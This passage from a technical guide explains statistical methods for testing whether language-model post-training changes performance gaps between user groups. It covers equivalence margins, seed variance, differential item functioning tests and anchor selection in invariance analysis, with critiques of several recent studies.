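items = (1.645 + 1.28)² × variance of d / margin²

For a 3-point margin, this gives about 3,500 items. If the true change is 1 point, the number rises to about 5,700, because the result has less room to vary before it crosses the margin. Singh's formula uses 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives too few items. Each of the two tests then has an 80% chance of success, but when the true change is zero, both succeed only about 60% of the time.

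The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of models on prediction error and found five pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 and all ten with a margin of 0.03. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. Four models had significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages, yet their results in the two languages still correctly counted as equivalent within that margin. A 10-point margin would be too wide for user groups, since it is more than three times the 3.1-point dialect gap that Yang found.

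It is better to base the margin on the harm a change would cause. A 3-point change in the gap means one group gains 30 more correct answers per 1,000 requests than the other, and the evaluator can ask whether that would matter for the tasks in the test. The evaluator must set the margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin calculated afterwards supports only a statement about which effects the data exclude. In the example, the evaluator could report that the test rules out a narrowing of more than 5.2 points, but could not claim that the groups gained equally.

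Few developers state a numerical margin for equivalence in advance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had done so.

### One checkpoint or the whole training recipe

The tests so far compare two particular sets of weights. That is enough for a developer deciding whether to release a checkpoint, because that is the only one users will get. A claim that a training recipe (the combination of data, method and settings) widens gaps is broader, because running the same recipe with a different random seed produces a different model. The seed controls things such as the order of the training examples.

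In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, researchers trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek reasoning test. This spread was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

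Other tasks vary less between seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation across five seeds was about 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 on another. Adding test items doesn't remove this variation, because it only makes the measurement of each run more precise. Wang found that on one question-answering test, models that differed only in their training seed produced statistically significant differences more often than chance in the choice of questions would explain. A statistically significant change in the gap from one checkpoint to another can therefore be real but caused by the seed.

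The choice of random seed may affect gap changes less than overall scores. If a bad seed lowers accuracy by 8 points for both groups, the loss cancels when the evaluator subtracts one group's gain from the other's. But if the seed mainly harms the model's Greek, the gap between English and Greek users will change too, so the evaluator has to measure how much the gap change varies between runs with different seeds.

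To test a recipe, the evaluator trains several models from the same starting checkpoint with different seeds and calculates the gap change for each. Suppose five runs give −2, −6, +1, −3 and 0 points. The average is −2 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the standard error is 2.7 / √5, or 1.2. With only five runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, rather than 1.96, so it runs from −5.4 to +1.4.

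This interval still leaves out data noise, because all five runs used the same items. The evaluator can account for it by resampling both the runs and the items in the bootstrap. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) averaged the effect of fine-tuning over three seeds in each of 24 languages, but some results used as few as three items, and repeated training can't make up for so few.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the gap change varies from run to run. With enough items to make data noise negligible, detecting an average gap change of 3 points with 80% probability requires about 6 runs if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, and about 19 if it is 4.4 points, as it was for the overall Greek scores. Li and colleagues' 20-point gap change in unfinished answers came from a single run of the recipe, so another run might give a different figure.

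## Finding the items that behave differently by matching on overall score

A gap change is an average across items, so it can't show which items improved more for one group of users than for another. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis tests items one at a time to find them. In its simplest forms, the analyst treats test-takers with similar overall scores as equally able and compares how often those in each group answer the item correctly. These forms don't need a latent-variable model such as the Rasch model.

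Matching on overall score requires many test-takers. Suppose an evaluator gives 150 language models every item in both a reference version (standard American English) and a focal version (another dialect). The score used to match each answer should be the model's score on the same version of the test. If a model gets 70% of the test right in standard English and 50% in the dialect, the evaluator compares its dialect answers with the standard English answers of models that scored 50% in standard English.

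Matching each model with itself would leave the overall gap between the versions in every comparison. If the dialect made every item harder by the same amount, the analysis could flag every item, even though none behaved differently from the others.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

Mantel and Haenszel published their method in 1959 for studies of disease, and it is now the most widely used DIF test of this kind. The evaluator sorts the models into bands by score, with the same cutoffs for both versions, and counts right and wrong answers to one item in each band. In this invented example, 50 models fall into each band on each version. (A model can be in the middle band for standard English and the low band for the dialect.)

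| Score band | Reference version, right / wrong | Focal version, right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 30 | 10 / 40 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 30 / 20 | 20 / 30 | 2.25 |
| High | 45 / 5 | 40 / 10 | 2.25 |

The odds ratio in the low band is (20 × 40) / (30 × 10). To combine the bands, the evaluator divides each product by the number of answers in its band, here 100. The evaluator then adds up the top values across bands, does the same for the bottom values, and divides the first sum by the second.

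common odds ratio = (8 + 9 + 4.5) / (3 + 4 + 2) = 2.39

At the same overall score, the odds of a right answer are therefore 2.39 times as high on the reference version as on the focal version. A model with a 50% chance of answering the focal version correctly would have about a 70% chance on the reference version.

To test whether chance could explain this, the evaluator calculates how many right answers the reference version would be expected to receive if the two versions were equally difficult. That is half the right answers in each band, or 15, 25 and 42.5. The actual counts are 20, 30 and 45, which is 12.5 more in total. If all the answers were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 3.9, so the difference is 3.2 standard deviations from zero (p ≈ 0.001).

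Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts the ratio to a scale called delta, on which negative values mean the item is harder for the focal group.

delta = −2.35 × ln(2.39) = −2.05

ETS then sorts items into three classes based on the size and statistical significance of the difference. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) gives the exact rule.

| Class | Rule for the size of delta, ignoring its sign | How ETS uses the item |
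|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1.0, or not significantly different from zero | Preferred |
| B | Everything else | Used if there are too few A items |
| C | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1.0 | Used only if essential, with a documented reason and a second reviewer's agreement |

The thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9. The item in the example is well past the size threshold for class C but barely passes the significance test. Its delta has a standard error of 0.64 by the usual formula, so it lies 1.65 standard errors beyond 1.0, almost exactly at the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

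Some summaries of the rule, including Briggs's tutorial, classify items only by the size of the difference. With few test-takers, that would put many items in classes B and C by chance. With many test-takers, even small differences become statistically significant. In Briggs's analysis of a 31-item mathematics test taken by 1,500 students, eight items showed significant differences between males and females, but only three had a delta above 1.0 and none reached 1.5.

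### Logistic regression and SIBTEST

Mantel-Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF, in which the advantage changes with ability. Suppose success rates in the three bands are 20%, 50% and 80% for the reference version and 40%, 50% and 60% for the focal version. The focal version is easier for weak models and harder for strong ones, but the common odds ratio is 1.

Logistic regression can detect this pattern.

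log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × version + b₃ × (score × version)

The analyst fits the regression with the score alone, then adds the version, then adds the product of the two. If adding the version improves the fit significantly, the item has uniform DIF. If adding the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. In the example, with the bands coded −1, 0 and 1 and the reference version coded 1, b₂ is zero and b₃ is 0.98, about three standard errors from zero.

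One item in Briggs's data shows the opposite result. About 28% of males and 16% of females answered it correctly, and Mantel-Haenszel gave a delta of −1.45. Adding gender to the regression improved the fit significantly (p < 0.0001), but adding the product of gender and score did not (p = 0.96). The item was harder for females by about the same amount in log-odds at every score.

SIBTEST, which Shealy and Stout introduced in 1993, compares average success instead of odds. The analyst divides the test into matching items and one or more studied items. At each score on the matching items, the analyst subtracts the focal group's average on the studied items from the reference group's, then averages these differences. In the Mantel-Haenszel example, the differences are 20, 20 and 10 points, for an average of about 17.

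SIBTEST also corrects the matching scores for measurement error. Suppose models average 70% in standard English and 50% in the dialect, and the test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between models. A model that scores 60% in standard English is below average there and was probably unlucky, so the best estimate of its true score is 62%. A model that scores 60% in the dialect is above average there and was probably lucky, so its estimate is 58%. Without the correction, an evaluator would treat the two models as equally able, and fair items would look harder in the dialect. With a reliability of 0.98, which a test of many hundreds of items might reach, the two estimates would differ by only 0.4 points instead of 4.

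Mantel-Haenszel is best when there are few models and the evaluator wants a single ratio to compare between checkpoints. Logistic regression is better when the advantage may depend on ability, which is a real risk when post-training raises ability. It can also include other variables, such as model size. SIBTEST is most useful when the matching test is short, or when the evaluator wants to test several items together, such as all those containing an idiom. A difference of 3 points on each of ten such items may be too small to detect separately but detectable in their total.

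### Purifying the matching score

If some items have DIF, matching on total score works poorly. Suppose faulty wording lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points on the dialect versions of 8 items in a 40-item test. Total scores in the dialect fall by 5 points, so a model that is equally able in both versions might score 60% in standard English and 55% in the dialect. The evaluator would then compare its dialect answers with the standard English answers of weaker models, and the other 32 items would look easier in the dialect than they are.

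Purification reduces this error. The evaluator runs a preliminary analysis, removes the flagged items from the matching score, and tests every item again with the new score. ETS does this once, according to Zieky, while other procedures repeat it until the list of flagged items stops changing. Purification works poorly when many items have DIF in the same direction, because those items distort the matching score used to judge every item. The evaluator then needs some other reason to trust a set of anchor items.

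A matching score can also be misleading even when every item is sound. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few geometry questions. Students with the same total score are well matched in algebra but perhaps not in geometry, so the geometry questions may show DIF only because one group is better at geometry.

Stewart and colleagues found a similar pattern in their test of harmful requests. When they matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall tendency to refuse, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 13 of 398 items. When they instead matched the models separately for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one item remained flagged. The 13 flags may still reflect real differences. If one developer's models are more willing to reproduce copyrighted text, for example, matching on the copyright items hides that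 difference.

An evaluator comparing user groups must also choose between matching on the whole-test score and matching on a narrower one. If post-training helps dialect speakers less with legal questions than with other questions, matching on the whole-test score can reveal the problem, but matching on the legal questions alone will hide it. The best approach is to match on the whole-test score first, then use narrower scores to help explain why items were flagged.

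### Repeating the test after post-training

Developers of open models often release both a base model and a post-trained one. An evaluator who has both versions of all 150 models can repeat the analysis on the post-trained ones, regrouping them into score bands by their new scores. Suppose the item's common odds ratio is now 1.2.

change = ln(1.2) − ln(2.39) = 0.18 − 0.87 = −0.69

The item's disadvantage for the focal group shrank by 0.69 log-odds, and its delta went from −2.05 to −0.43. The evaluator should compare the log odds ratios rather than the ETS classes, because an item can change class when its delta moves only from −1.05 to −0.95.

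Even a change of 0.69 in the log odds ratio is uncertain with 150 models. The first log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.27. If the second has the same standard error and the two are independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.38, and its 95% interval runs from −1.44 to +0.06.

The change in an item's disadvantage is also relative to the rest of the test. Matching on the new scores removes any change post-training made to the overall gap between groups, so an item's disadvantage can shrink while the overall gap grows, as long as the gap grew more on the other items. Evaluators therefore need to report the change in the overall gap alongside the item results.

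Ceiling effects can also distort the comparison. If every model in the high band answers both versions correctly after post-training, that band adds nothing to either sum in the odds ratio. The ratio after post-training would then describe only the weaker models, while the ratio before it describes models of all abilities.

Stanford AIMS Lab proposes grouping models by type of training, which can also identify items that post-training helped unusually much or little. To compare user groups, the evaluator would have to run that comparison separately on each group's version of the items.

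### When the test-takers are related models

The usual formulas assume that every answer comes from a different, independent test-taker. Here each model answers both versions, and because both test the same fact, a model that gets one right will tend to get the other right too. As in the test of the gap change, ignoring this pairing usually makes the standard error too large, so the evaluator may miss real DIF.

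A more serious problem is that many models are near copies of one another. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 models from a public leaderboard and found only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. Models built on the same base probably share many of its strengths and weaknesses in handling a dialect.

Suppose the 150 models in the example come from 15 families of ten, and the difference between versions has a correlation of 0.3 within families. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 150 models provide about as much information as 41 independent ones. Leaving aside the effect of pairing, the standard error of the log odds ratio rises from 0.27 to 0.52. The ratio of 2.39 is no longer significantly different from 1, so the item moves from class C to class A.

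A cluster bootstrap deals with both problems if the evaluator resamples whole model families instead of passages and has more than a handful of families. For each sample, the evaluator sorts the models into bands again and recalculates both odds ratios and the change between them. Keeping one model from each family is simpler but discards data.

To set their cutoff for flagging items, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of responses without DIF and recorded the largest test statistic in each. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of those maximums. This guards against false alarms from testing hundreds of items, but they warn that similarities among one developer's models may still have inflated their results.

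The evaluator can also use the reworded standard English items, which serve as a control for rewriting, as a placebo test of the whole procedure. When the evaluator compares them with the originals using the same models, any flags must come from chance, dependence between models or the rewording itself. The dialect comparison should produce clearly more flags than this placebo comparison.

None of these remedies helps an evaluator who has only two checkpoints. Suppose the earlier checkpoint scores 60% in standard English and 50% in the dialect. To match on score, the evaluator needs answers from a model that scored 50% in standard English, and may not have any. Running each checkpoint a thousand times doesn't solve this, because a checkpoint scores about the same on every run.

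Other developers' models can provide the missing comparison. Suppose a post-trained checkpoint scores in the high band on both versions. In the table, models in that band answered the reference version of the item correctly 90% of the time and the focal version 80% of the time. If the checkpoint answers the reference version correctly in 45 of 50 attempts (90%) but the focal version in only 27 of 50 (54%), it matches those models on the reference version and is 26 percentage points below them on the focal version.

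That shortfall may still be ordinary, since models with equal scores differ on individual items. The evaluator should also run the other models repeatedly and count how many fall as far below their band's average. Doing the same for the earlier checkpoint shows whether the shortfall appeared during post-training. Without other models, the evaluator can't use matching and has to compare the change in each item's gap with the average change.

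### A test of humans against chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) treated humans as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group. They used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and a 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times, giving 120 sets of answers per test. For each item, the researchers matched humans and chatbots on their scores on the rest of the test.

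| Test | Items | Flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 22 | 17 | 10 |
| Entrance exam | 40 | 29 | 10 |

To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of 60 humans and repeated both analyses 50 times for each test. Mantel-Haenszel flagged some items in up to 10% of these runs. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry items in at least 8 of the 50 runs. Scores on those three items barely correlated with scores on the rest of the test (0.04 to 0.11). The researchers recommend logistic regression, limited to items whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.2.

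The case against Mantel-Haenszel is weaker than the researchers suggest. Across all the placebo comparisons, it raised false alarms about 3% of the time, within what a 5% significance level allows. On the chemistry test, logistic regression raised at least as many false alarms as Mantel-Haenszel. Logistic regression flagged fewer items in the main analysis partly because the researchers also required a minimum improvement in fit.

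The placebo runs also can't show how often either method raises false alarms about chatbots, because each placebo group was made up of 60 different people, while the chatbot group was made up of repeated runs of six models. If one model makes the same mistake on an item in every run, it can look as if 20 test-takers made that mistake independently.

The published results also conflict on direction. Both methods flagged the same 20 items, but for every item they gave opposite results for which group had the advantage. On one of these chemistry items, 92% of chatbot answers and 43% of student answers were correct, although the two groups had similar overall scores. Logistic regression indicates a chatbot advantage on this item, and Mantel-Haenszel indicates a disadvantage. The researchers most likely read the Mantel-Haenszel ratio backwards. Software packages differ in which group they put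 in the numerator, so an evaluator should check the direction against the raw counts.

Two chemistry experts then read the items that logistic regression had flagged. They concluded that chatbots did relatively well on questions that required applying a standard rule, and relatively badly on those with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew which group each item favoured before they read it, and they didn't examine the unflagged items, where diagrams may be just as common.

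### Reading flagged items before removing them

A statistical flag doesn't show whether an item is faulty. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) studied 42,180 English and mathematics items written for American students in grades 3 to 11. They trained a language model to predict each item's DIF from its text, then identified the words that most affected the predictions. The text explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% between Native American and White students, a comparison for which there was much less data.

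Many of the influential words were terms from the subjects being tested, such as "summarize" and "equation". Words that favoured girls tended to appear in writing tasks. The researchers suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score, and that writing items stand out because the tests contain relatively few of them. Zieky's geometry example shows the same effect. Removing those items would remove a skill that the test is supposed to measure.

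Other words were harder to explain. Items containing names such as "John" and "Karen" tended to favour White students, and some influential words were common ones like "a" and "for". These are correlations, so changing a name might not change the DIF. For example, if one group is better at reading stories, deleting "read the following story" from the instructions won't help the other group.

Some flags occur by chance and have no explanation. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when a test flags only about 5% of items, a sizeable share may be false alarms. Testing 400 sound items at the 5% level would produce about 20 flags by chance, and a reader who looks hard enough can probably come up with an explanation for most of them. Mixing in unflagged items, and hiding which are which, makes readers less likely to explain chance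 flags this way.

Removing flagged items automatically is especially risky in a study of post-training, because they may be the ones on which the model fails a group. Suppose the focal group trails by 40 points on 10 items and by 2 points on the other 90. Removing the 10 items would shrink the overall gap from 5.8 points to 2. If the dialect versions of those items left out a necessary fact, the evaluator should repair them and run every checkpoint again. If speakers of the dialect confirm that the wording is clear and natural, the evaluator should keep the items, because the 40-point gap is part of what the study set out to measure.

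## Testing invariance with latent-variable models and choosing anchor items

Matching treats a model's overall score as its ability. Latent-variable models instead treat ability as an unobserved quantity and estimate it together with the properties of the items. They can test all the items for invariance at once, and they bring into the open an assumption that matching hides, which is how the analyst puts two groups on one scale. Like matching, they need many test-takers, so the examples again suppose that many models have answered both versions of every item, before and after post-training. (An evaluator with only two checkpoints has to model post-training itself as a treatment.)

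### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers who work with questionnaires usually describe each item by a straight line, in a method called factor analysis.

answer = intercept + loading × ability + error

An item's loading corresponds to its discrimination in IRT, and its intercept corresponds to its difficulty, except that a higher intercept means an easier item. To test invariance, the analyst fits the model to all groups together and adds constraints in a fixed order.

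| Level | What must be the same in every group | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which ability | Only the structure of the test |
| Metric, or weak | Loadings (discriminations) as well | Differences within each group, such as gains |
| Scalar, or strong | Intercepts (difficulties) as well | Average ability between groups |

Strict invariance also requires equal error variances, but the IRT models used here have no separate error term.

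Suppose an arithmetic test uses long word problems. If the standard English versions measure only arithmetic, but the dialect versions also measure how well a model reads the dialect, configural invariance fails and the two scores measure different things. This problem can arise even within one language. Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between models' abilities on the science and technology questions in MMLU and on the rest, which is close to a single ability. Yet choosing the top 50 models by overall score left out 22% of the models best suited to science and technology.

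*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says that comparisons between groups can't be interpreted until the analyst has shown scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answers. It treats comparisons between versions of one model as a question of reliability and stability, which makes sense if the versions should behave alike. But post-training is meant to change the model, so an evaluator who wants to call the change a gain in ability also needs invariance across checkpoints. With two user groups and two checkpoints, the analysis has four groups.

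To compare two levels, the analyst uses a likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers under a fitted model.

statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood of the looser model − log-likelihood of the stricter model)

If the added constraints are true, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of added constraints. In large samples, this test rejects the constraints even when the differences are trivial, so analysts also look at fit indices. For a perfect fit, the comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0. By the usual criteria, added constraints are acceptable if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

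*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* gives figures comparing simulated men and women. The last two columns show the change from the level above.

| Level | Chi-square (degrees of freedom) | CFI | Rise in chi-square | Fall in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1,114.5 (520) | 0.954 | | |
| Metric | 1,151.4 (539) | 0.953 | 36.9 (19) | 0.001 |
| Scalar | 1,424.0 (558) | 0.932 | 272.6 (19) | 0.021 |

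The two criteria give different results for metric invariance. If these are ordinary chi-square values, the rise of 36.9 is significant (p ≈ 0.008), but the fall in CFI is negligible. Scalar invariance fails on both criteria, so these data do not support comparing the men's and women's average scores.

A small change in fit doesn't support invariance if the configural model fits badly to begin with. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports that CFI never fell by more than 0.002 as constraints were added, and concludes that comparisons between groups of students are sound. But the configural model's CFI was only about 0.90, which the paper calls borderline, so the constraints were added to a model that already left some of the structure unexplained.

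### The likelihood-ratio test for one item

A failed scalar test does not show which items caused the failure. Halpin notes that analysts who must decide whether to keep, revise or drop individual items therefore usually skip these levels and test each item directly.

1. Fit an IRT model in which every item has the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups. Set the reference group's ability to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and estimate both figures for the focal group.
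2. Fit the model again, letting the studied item have its own difficulty and discrimination in the focal group.
3. Compare the two log-likelihoods. The second model has two extra parameters, so the test has two degrees of freedom. If the log-likelihood rises from −5,210 to −5,204, the statistic is 12 (p ≈ 0.002), and the item has DIF.
4. Repeat for every item.

Halpin's worked example tests eight questions about depression for differences between males and females. Each question has four ordered answers, so each test has four degrees of freedom. The test statistic was 31.4 for "go to their room and cry" and 17.2 for "feel restless and walk around", while no other item exceeded 7.4. When Halpin removed these two items from the anchor set and tested them again, the statistics fell to 26.9 and 12.6. A statistic of 12.6 has a p-value of 0.013, which would not be significant after a simple correction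 for eight tests. Letting both items differ between the groups changed the estimated gender difference in depression.

Step 2 uses all the other items as anchors, so its result is only as reliable as the assumption that those items, taken together, function alike in both groups.

### Why the responses cannot fix the scale

Anchors are necessary because adding a constant c to a group's abilities and item difficulties leaves every prediction of the Rasch model unchanged, and c can differ for each combination of user group and checkpoint. In the two-parameter model, multiplying abilities and difficulties by some number and dividing discriminations by it also leaves every prediction unchanged. Anchors for this model must therefore fix both the zero point and the size of the unit.

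Suppose post-training makes every item 0.5 harder in group B's version and leaves B's ability unchanged. Setting c to −0.5 gives an equally good description in which no item became harder and B's ability fell by 0.5. A likelihood-ratio test will flag no items, and the whole loss will appear as a drop in ability.

Now suppose only 30% of the items become harder, by 1.0 each. If the analyst sets the scale so that average difficulty stays the same, B's ability appears to fall by 0.3. The affected items then look 0.7 harder, and the others look 0.3 easier. With enough data, the test will flag every item.

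A finding of "no DIF" therefore means that any unequal change was spread evenly across the items, not that post-training changed the model equally for both groups.

Some quantities do not depend on the choice of c. The difference between an affected item and an untouched one is 1.0 on either scale, since 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1.0. Wallin and Huang describe methods that test these pairwise differences and so need no anchors. However, a pairwise difference does not identify which of the two items changed, and a test of 100 items has 4,950 pairs. The total change on each item does not depend on c either. In the example, group B loses 1.0 in log-odds on three items in ten and nothing on the rest, whether the analyst attributes the loss to ability or difficulty.

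### Ways to choose anchors

Every rule for choosing anchors fills in the missing information with an assumption about how DIF is distributed. In the invented cases below, B's ability never changes, but some of the ten items become harder in B's version. The figures show the change in B's ability that we would estimate under each rule with unlimited data.

| Rule for setting the scale | Three items harder by 1.0 | Six items harder by 1.0 | Six items harder by 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 |
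|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift is zero | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.54 |
| Median shift is zero | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Most common shift is zero | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Anchors known to be unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average rule is right only if items that became harder balance items that became easier. Bayesian methods that assume many small differences centred on zero behave similarly. The median rule minimises the sum of the absolute shifts, which suits a test where most items are free of DIF. Penalised methods, which shrink small DIF estimates to zero, rely on a similar assumption.

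Purification first tests each item using all the others as anchors, and it works if this first pass flags only the faulty items. In the three-item case, the untouched items look about 0.3 easier on the first pass, so with a large enough sample the test will flag them too, leaving no anchors. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2022) cites earlier simulations in which two-stage purification produced too many false alarms once about a quarter of the items had DIF in the same direction.

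Wallin and Huang explain that a short set of anchors is less likely to include a faulty item but links the groups less precisely. They also warn that even if a procedure settles on a stable set of anchors, those items may not be invariant.

Halpin's alternative, robust scaling, looks for the most common shift without choosing anchors first.

1. Fit the IRT model separately in each group, setting average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in both.
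2. For each item, divide the difference between the groups' intercepts by the item's discrimination. If the item has no DIF, the result is the difference in average ability between the groups, in standard deviations.
3. Start from a value in the middle of these estimates, such as their median.
4. Average the estimates again, giving less weight to those further from the current value and none to those beyond a cutoff of about two standard errors.
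5. Repeat until the average stops changing, and flag the items with zero weight.

The weight in step 4 is (1 − (distance / cutoff)²)², so an item halfway to the cutoff gets a weight of about 0.56.

The documentation for Halpin's *robustDIF* software (2026) includes a five-item example in which the true difference in ability is 0.5 and the first item has DIF of 0.5. The items give estimates of 0.73, 0.38, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.02 for the difference in ability. Robust scaling gives 0.38 and flags the first item. The plain average is also 0.38, because the last item's low estimate, which has a large standard error, happens to offset the first item's high one. Halpin recommends comparing the plain and robust estimates to check whether DIF affects conclusions about ability. Here the comparison finds no effect (p = 0.97), even though the first item has DIF.

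Halpin (2024) proves in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* that the robust estimate approaches the most common shift as the number of respondents grows, provided one shift is more common than any other. If all the faulty items share the same shift, the method works as long as they make up less than half the test. If every faulty item has a different shift, two sound items are enough.

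In Halpin's simulations with 16 items and 500 respondents per group, the robust method kept false alarms acceptable until 7 items were 0.5 harder for the same group. The likelihood-ratio test, Mantel-Haenszel and a penalised method did about as well when few items had DIF, but deteriorated sooner as that number grew. When only one item had DIF, the likelihood-ratio test was usually better at finding it than the robust method.

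The two methods can give very different results on real data. Halpin compared Fiji and Vietnam on ten survey questions about young children's learning. When difficulty and discrimination were tested together, the likelihood-ratio method flagged all ten questions, leaving none to anchor the comparison. Robust scaling left three unflagged.

The proof requires standard errors much smaller than the differences between items, but an evaluator may have only 100 language models. At success rates near 50%, the standard error would then be about 0.2 for one difficulty and 0.28 for the difference between two versions, so a shift of 0.5 would often go unnoticed. More importantly, the most common shift may not be the right zero point. If post-training made 60% of the items harder for group B by the same amount, robust scaling would treat that as a loss of ability and report that the other 40% had become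 easier.

The best anchors are justified by evidence other than the model's responses. An evaluator could use items that people who know both language varieties solve equally well in each, or items that are almost identical in both, such as bare equations. This supports the assumption that the wording is equally hard, although a model may still handle it differently. The evaluator should choose these items before seeing the later checkpoint's results, then repeat the analysis with robust scaling. If the two methods disagree, the report should give both results and the total change on each item, which does not depend on either method.

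### Two studies of translated tests

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that translation leaves an item's difficulty unchanged. Dhar and colleagues (2026) instead let difficulty vary by language and report that it often does.

Zhang and colleagues give each item one difficulty for both English and the local language, and give each model a separate ability for each language and question type.

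log-odds = ability (model, question type, language) − difficulty (item)

Subtracting one language's results from the other's removes the item's difficulty and leaves a difference in ability, which also includes any average effect of translation. Native speakers rated the English translations of the culture-specific questions and found serious errors in between 0% (Telugu) and 7% (Nepali) of them. The researchers kept only the translations with the top rating, but a faithful translation can still be harder for a model than the original.

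This matters because the general questions were translated from English into the local language, while the culture-specific ones were translated from the local language into English. If translation always lowers a model's performance by the same amount, t, the local language looks worse by t on general questions and better by t on cultural ones. The study subtracts the first gap from the second, which adds 2t to the local language's apparent advantage in cultural knowledge. That advantage averaged about 0.75 across the 13 languages, so a value of t of 0.38, or about 9 percentage points at a success rate near 50%, could produce all of it.

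The advantage of Chinese on cultural questions was 0.70 larger in Chinese models than in others. A loss from translation that was common to all models would not explain this difference. Better cultural knowledge in the Chinese models would, but so would their having seen the original exam questions in training.

The study also tested five models that developers had adapted to one language. Each gap is a model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English, and the figure in brackets is how far that gap exceeds the average for general-purpose models in the same language.

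| Model | Language | Gap on cultural questions | Gap on general questions | Cultural gap minus general gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri-8B | Greek | 0.39 (+0.65) | −0.44 (+0.33) | 0.83 (+0.32) |
| Meltemi-7B | Greek | 0.48 (+0.74) | −0.47 (+0.30) | 0.94 (+0.44) |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Polish | 0.75 (+0.64) | −0.41 (+0.25) | 1.16 (+0.40) |
| PersianMind | Persian | 0.14 (+0.18) | −0.55 (+0.34) | 0.69 (−0.16) |
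| AceGPT-v2-8B | Arabic | 0.31 (+0.36) | −0.23 (+0.52) | 0.54 (−0.16) |

All five models had a smaller gap between English and the local language on general questions than the average general-purpose model, and all did better in the local language on cultural questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish, but mainly improved language skills in Persian and Arabic.

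The comparison cannot establish that, because it compares the adapted models with other models rather than with the ones they were built from. A base model might already have been better than average in Greek. The gap would also narrow if adaptation made a model worse in English. Some of the adapted models also had further pretraining, so the figures do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Krikri is built on Llama 3.1 8B, which the study also tested, so at least one direct before-and-after comparison was possible.

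Dhar and colleagues gave 103 models 400 questions from a translated version of MMLU in seven languages, in addition to mathematics problems from the MGSM benchmark. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each language, used anchor items to align it with English, and tested the remaining items for DIF. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items had significant DIF. The MMLU rate ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. Difficulty shifts in either direction averaged 1.14 log-odds on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU.

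Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. On MGSM, that gave 63 anchors and left the 187 less stable items to test. If none of the anchors has DIF, the 48% rate among the tested items becomes about 36% across all 250 MGSM items.

Ranks are also a poor measure of shifts. If translation makes every item 0.5 harder, no rank changes. An item much harder than all the others can become 1.0 easier and still rank hardest, while an item with many others close to it in difficulty can move many places after a tiny shift. The MMLU results may be an example of this problem. Science subjects had more consistent difficulty ranks across languages than other subjects, yet the science and technology questions had the highest DIF rate of any subject group, at 45%. This may be because their difficulties are more spread out, so items can shift further without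 changing rank.

The study also fails to establish equal discriminations across languages before testing difficulty. On MGSM, discrimination estimates from two languages correlated at only about 0.10 on average. Noise alone does not explain this, because estimates from two halves of the models within one language correlated at about 0.61. Metric invariance therefore looks doubtful. The Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination, so a difference in discrimination can show up as a false difference in difficulty.

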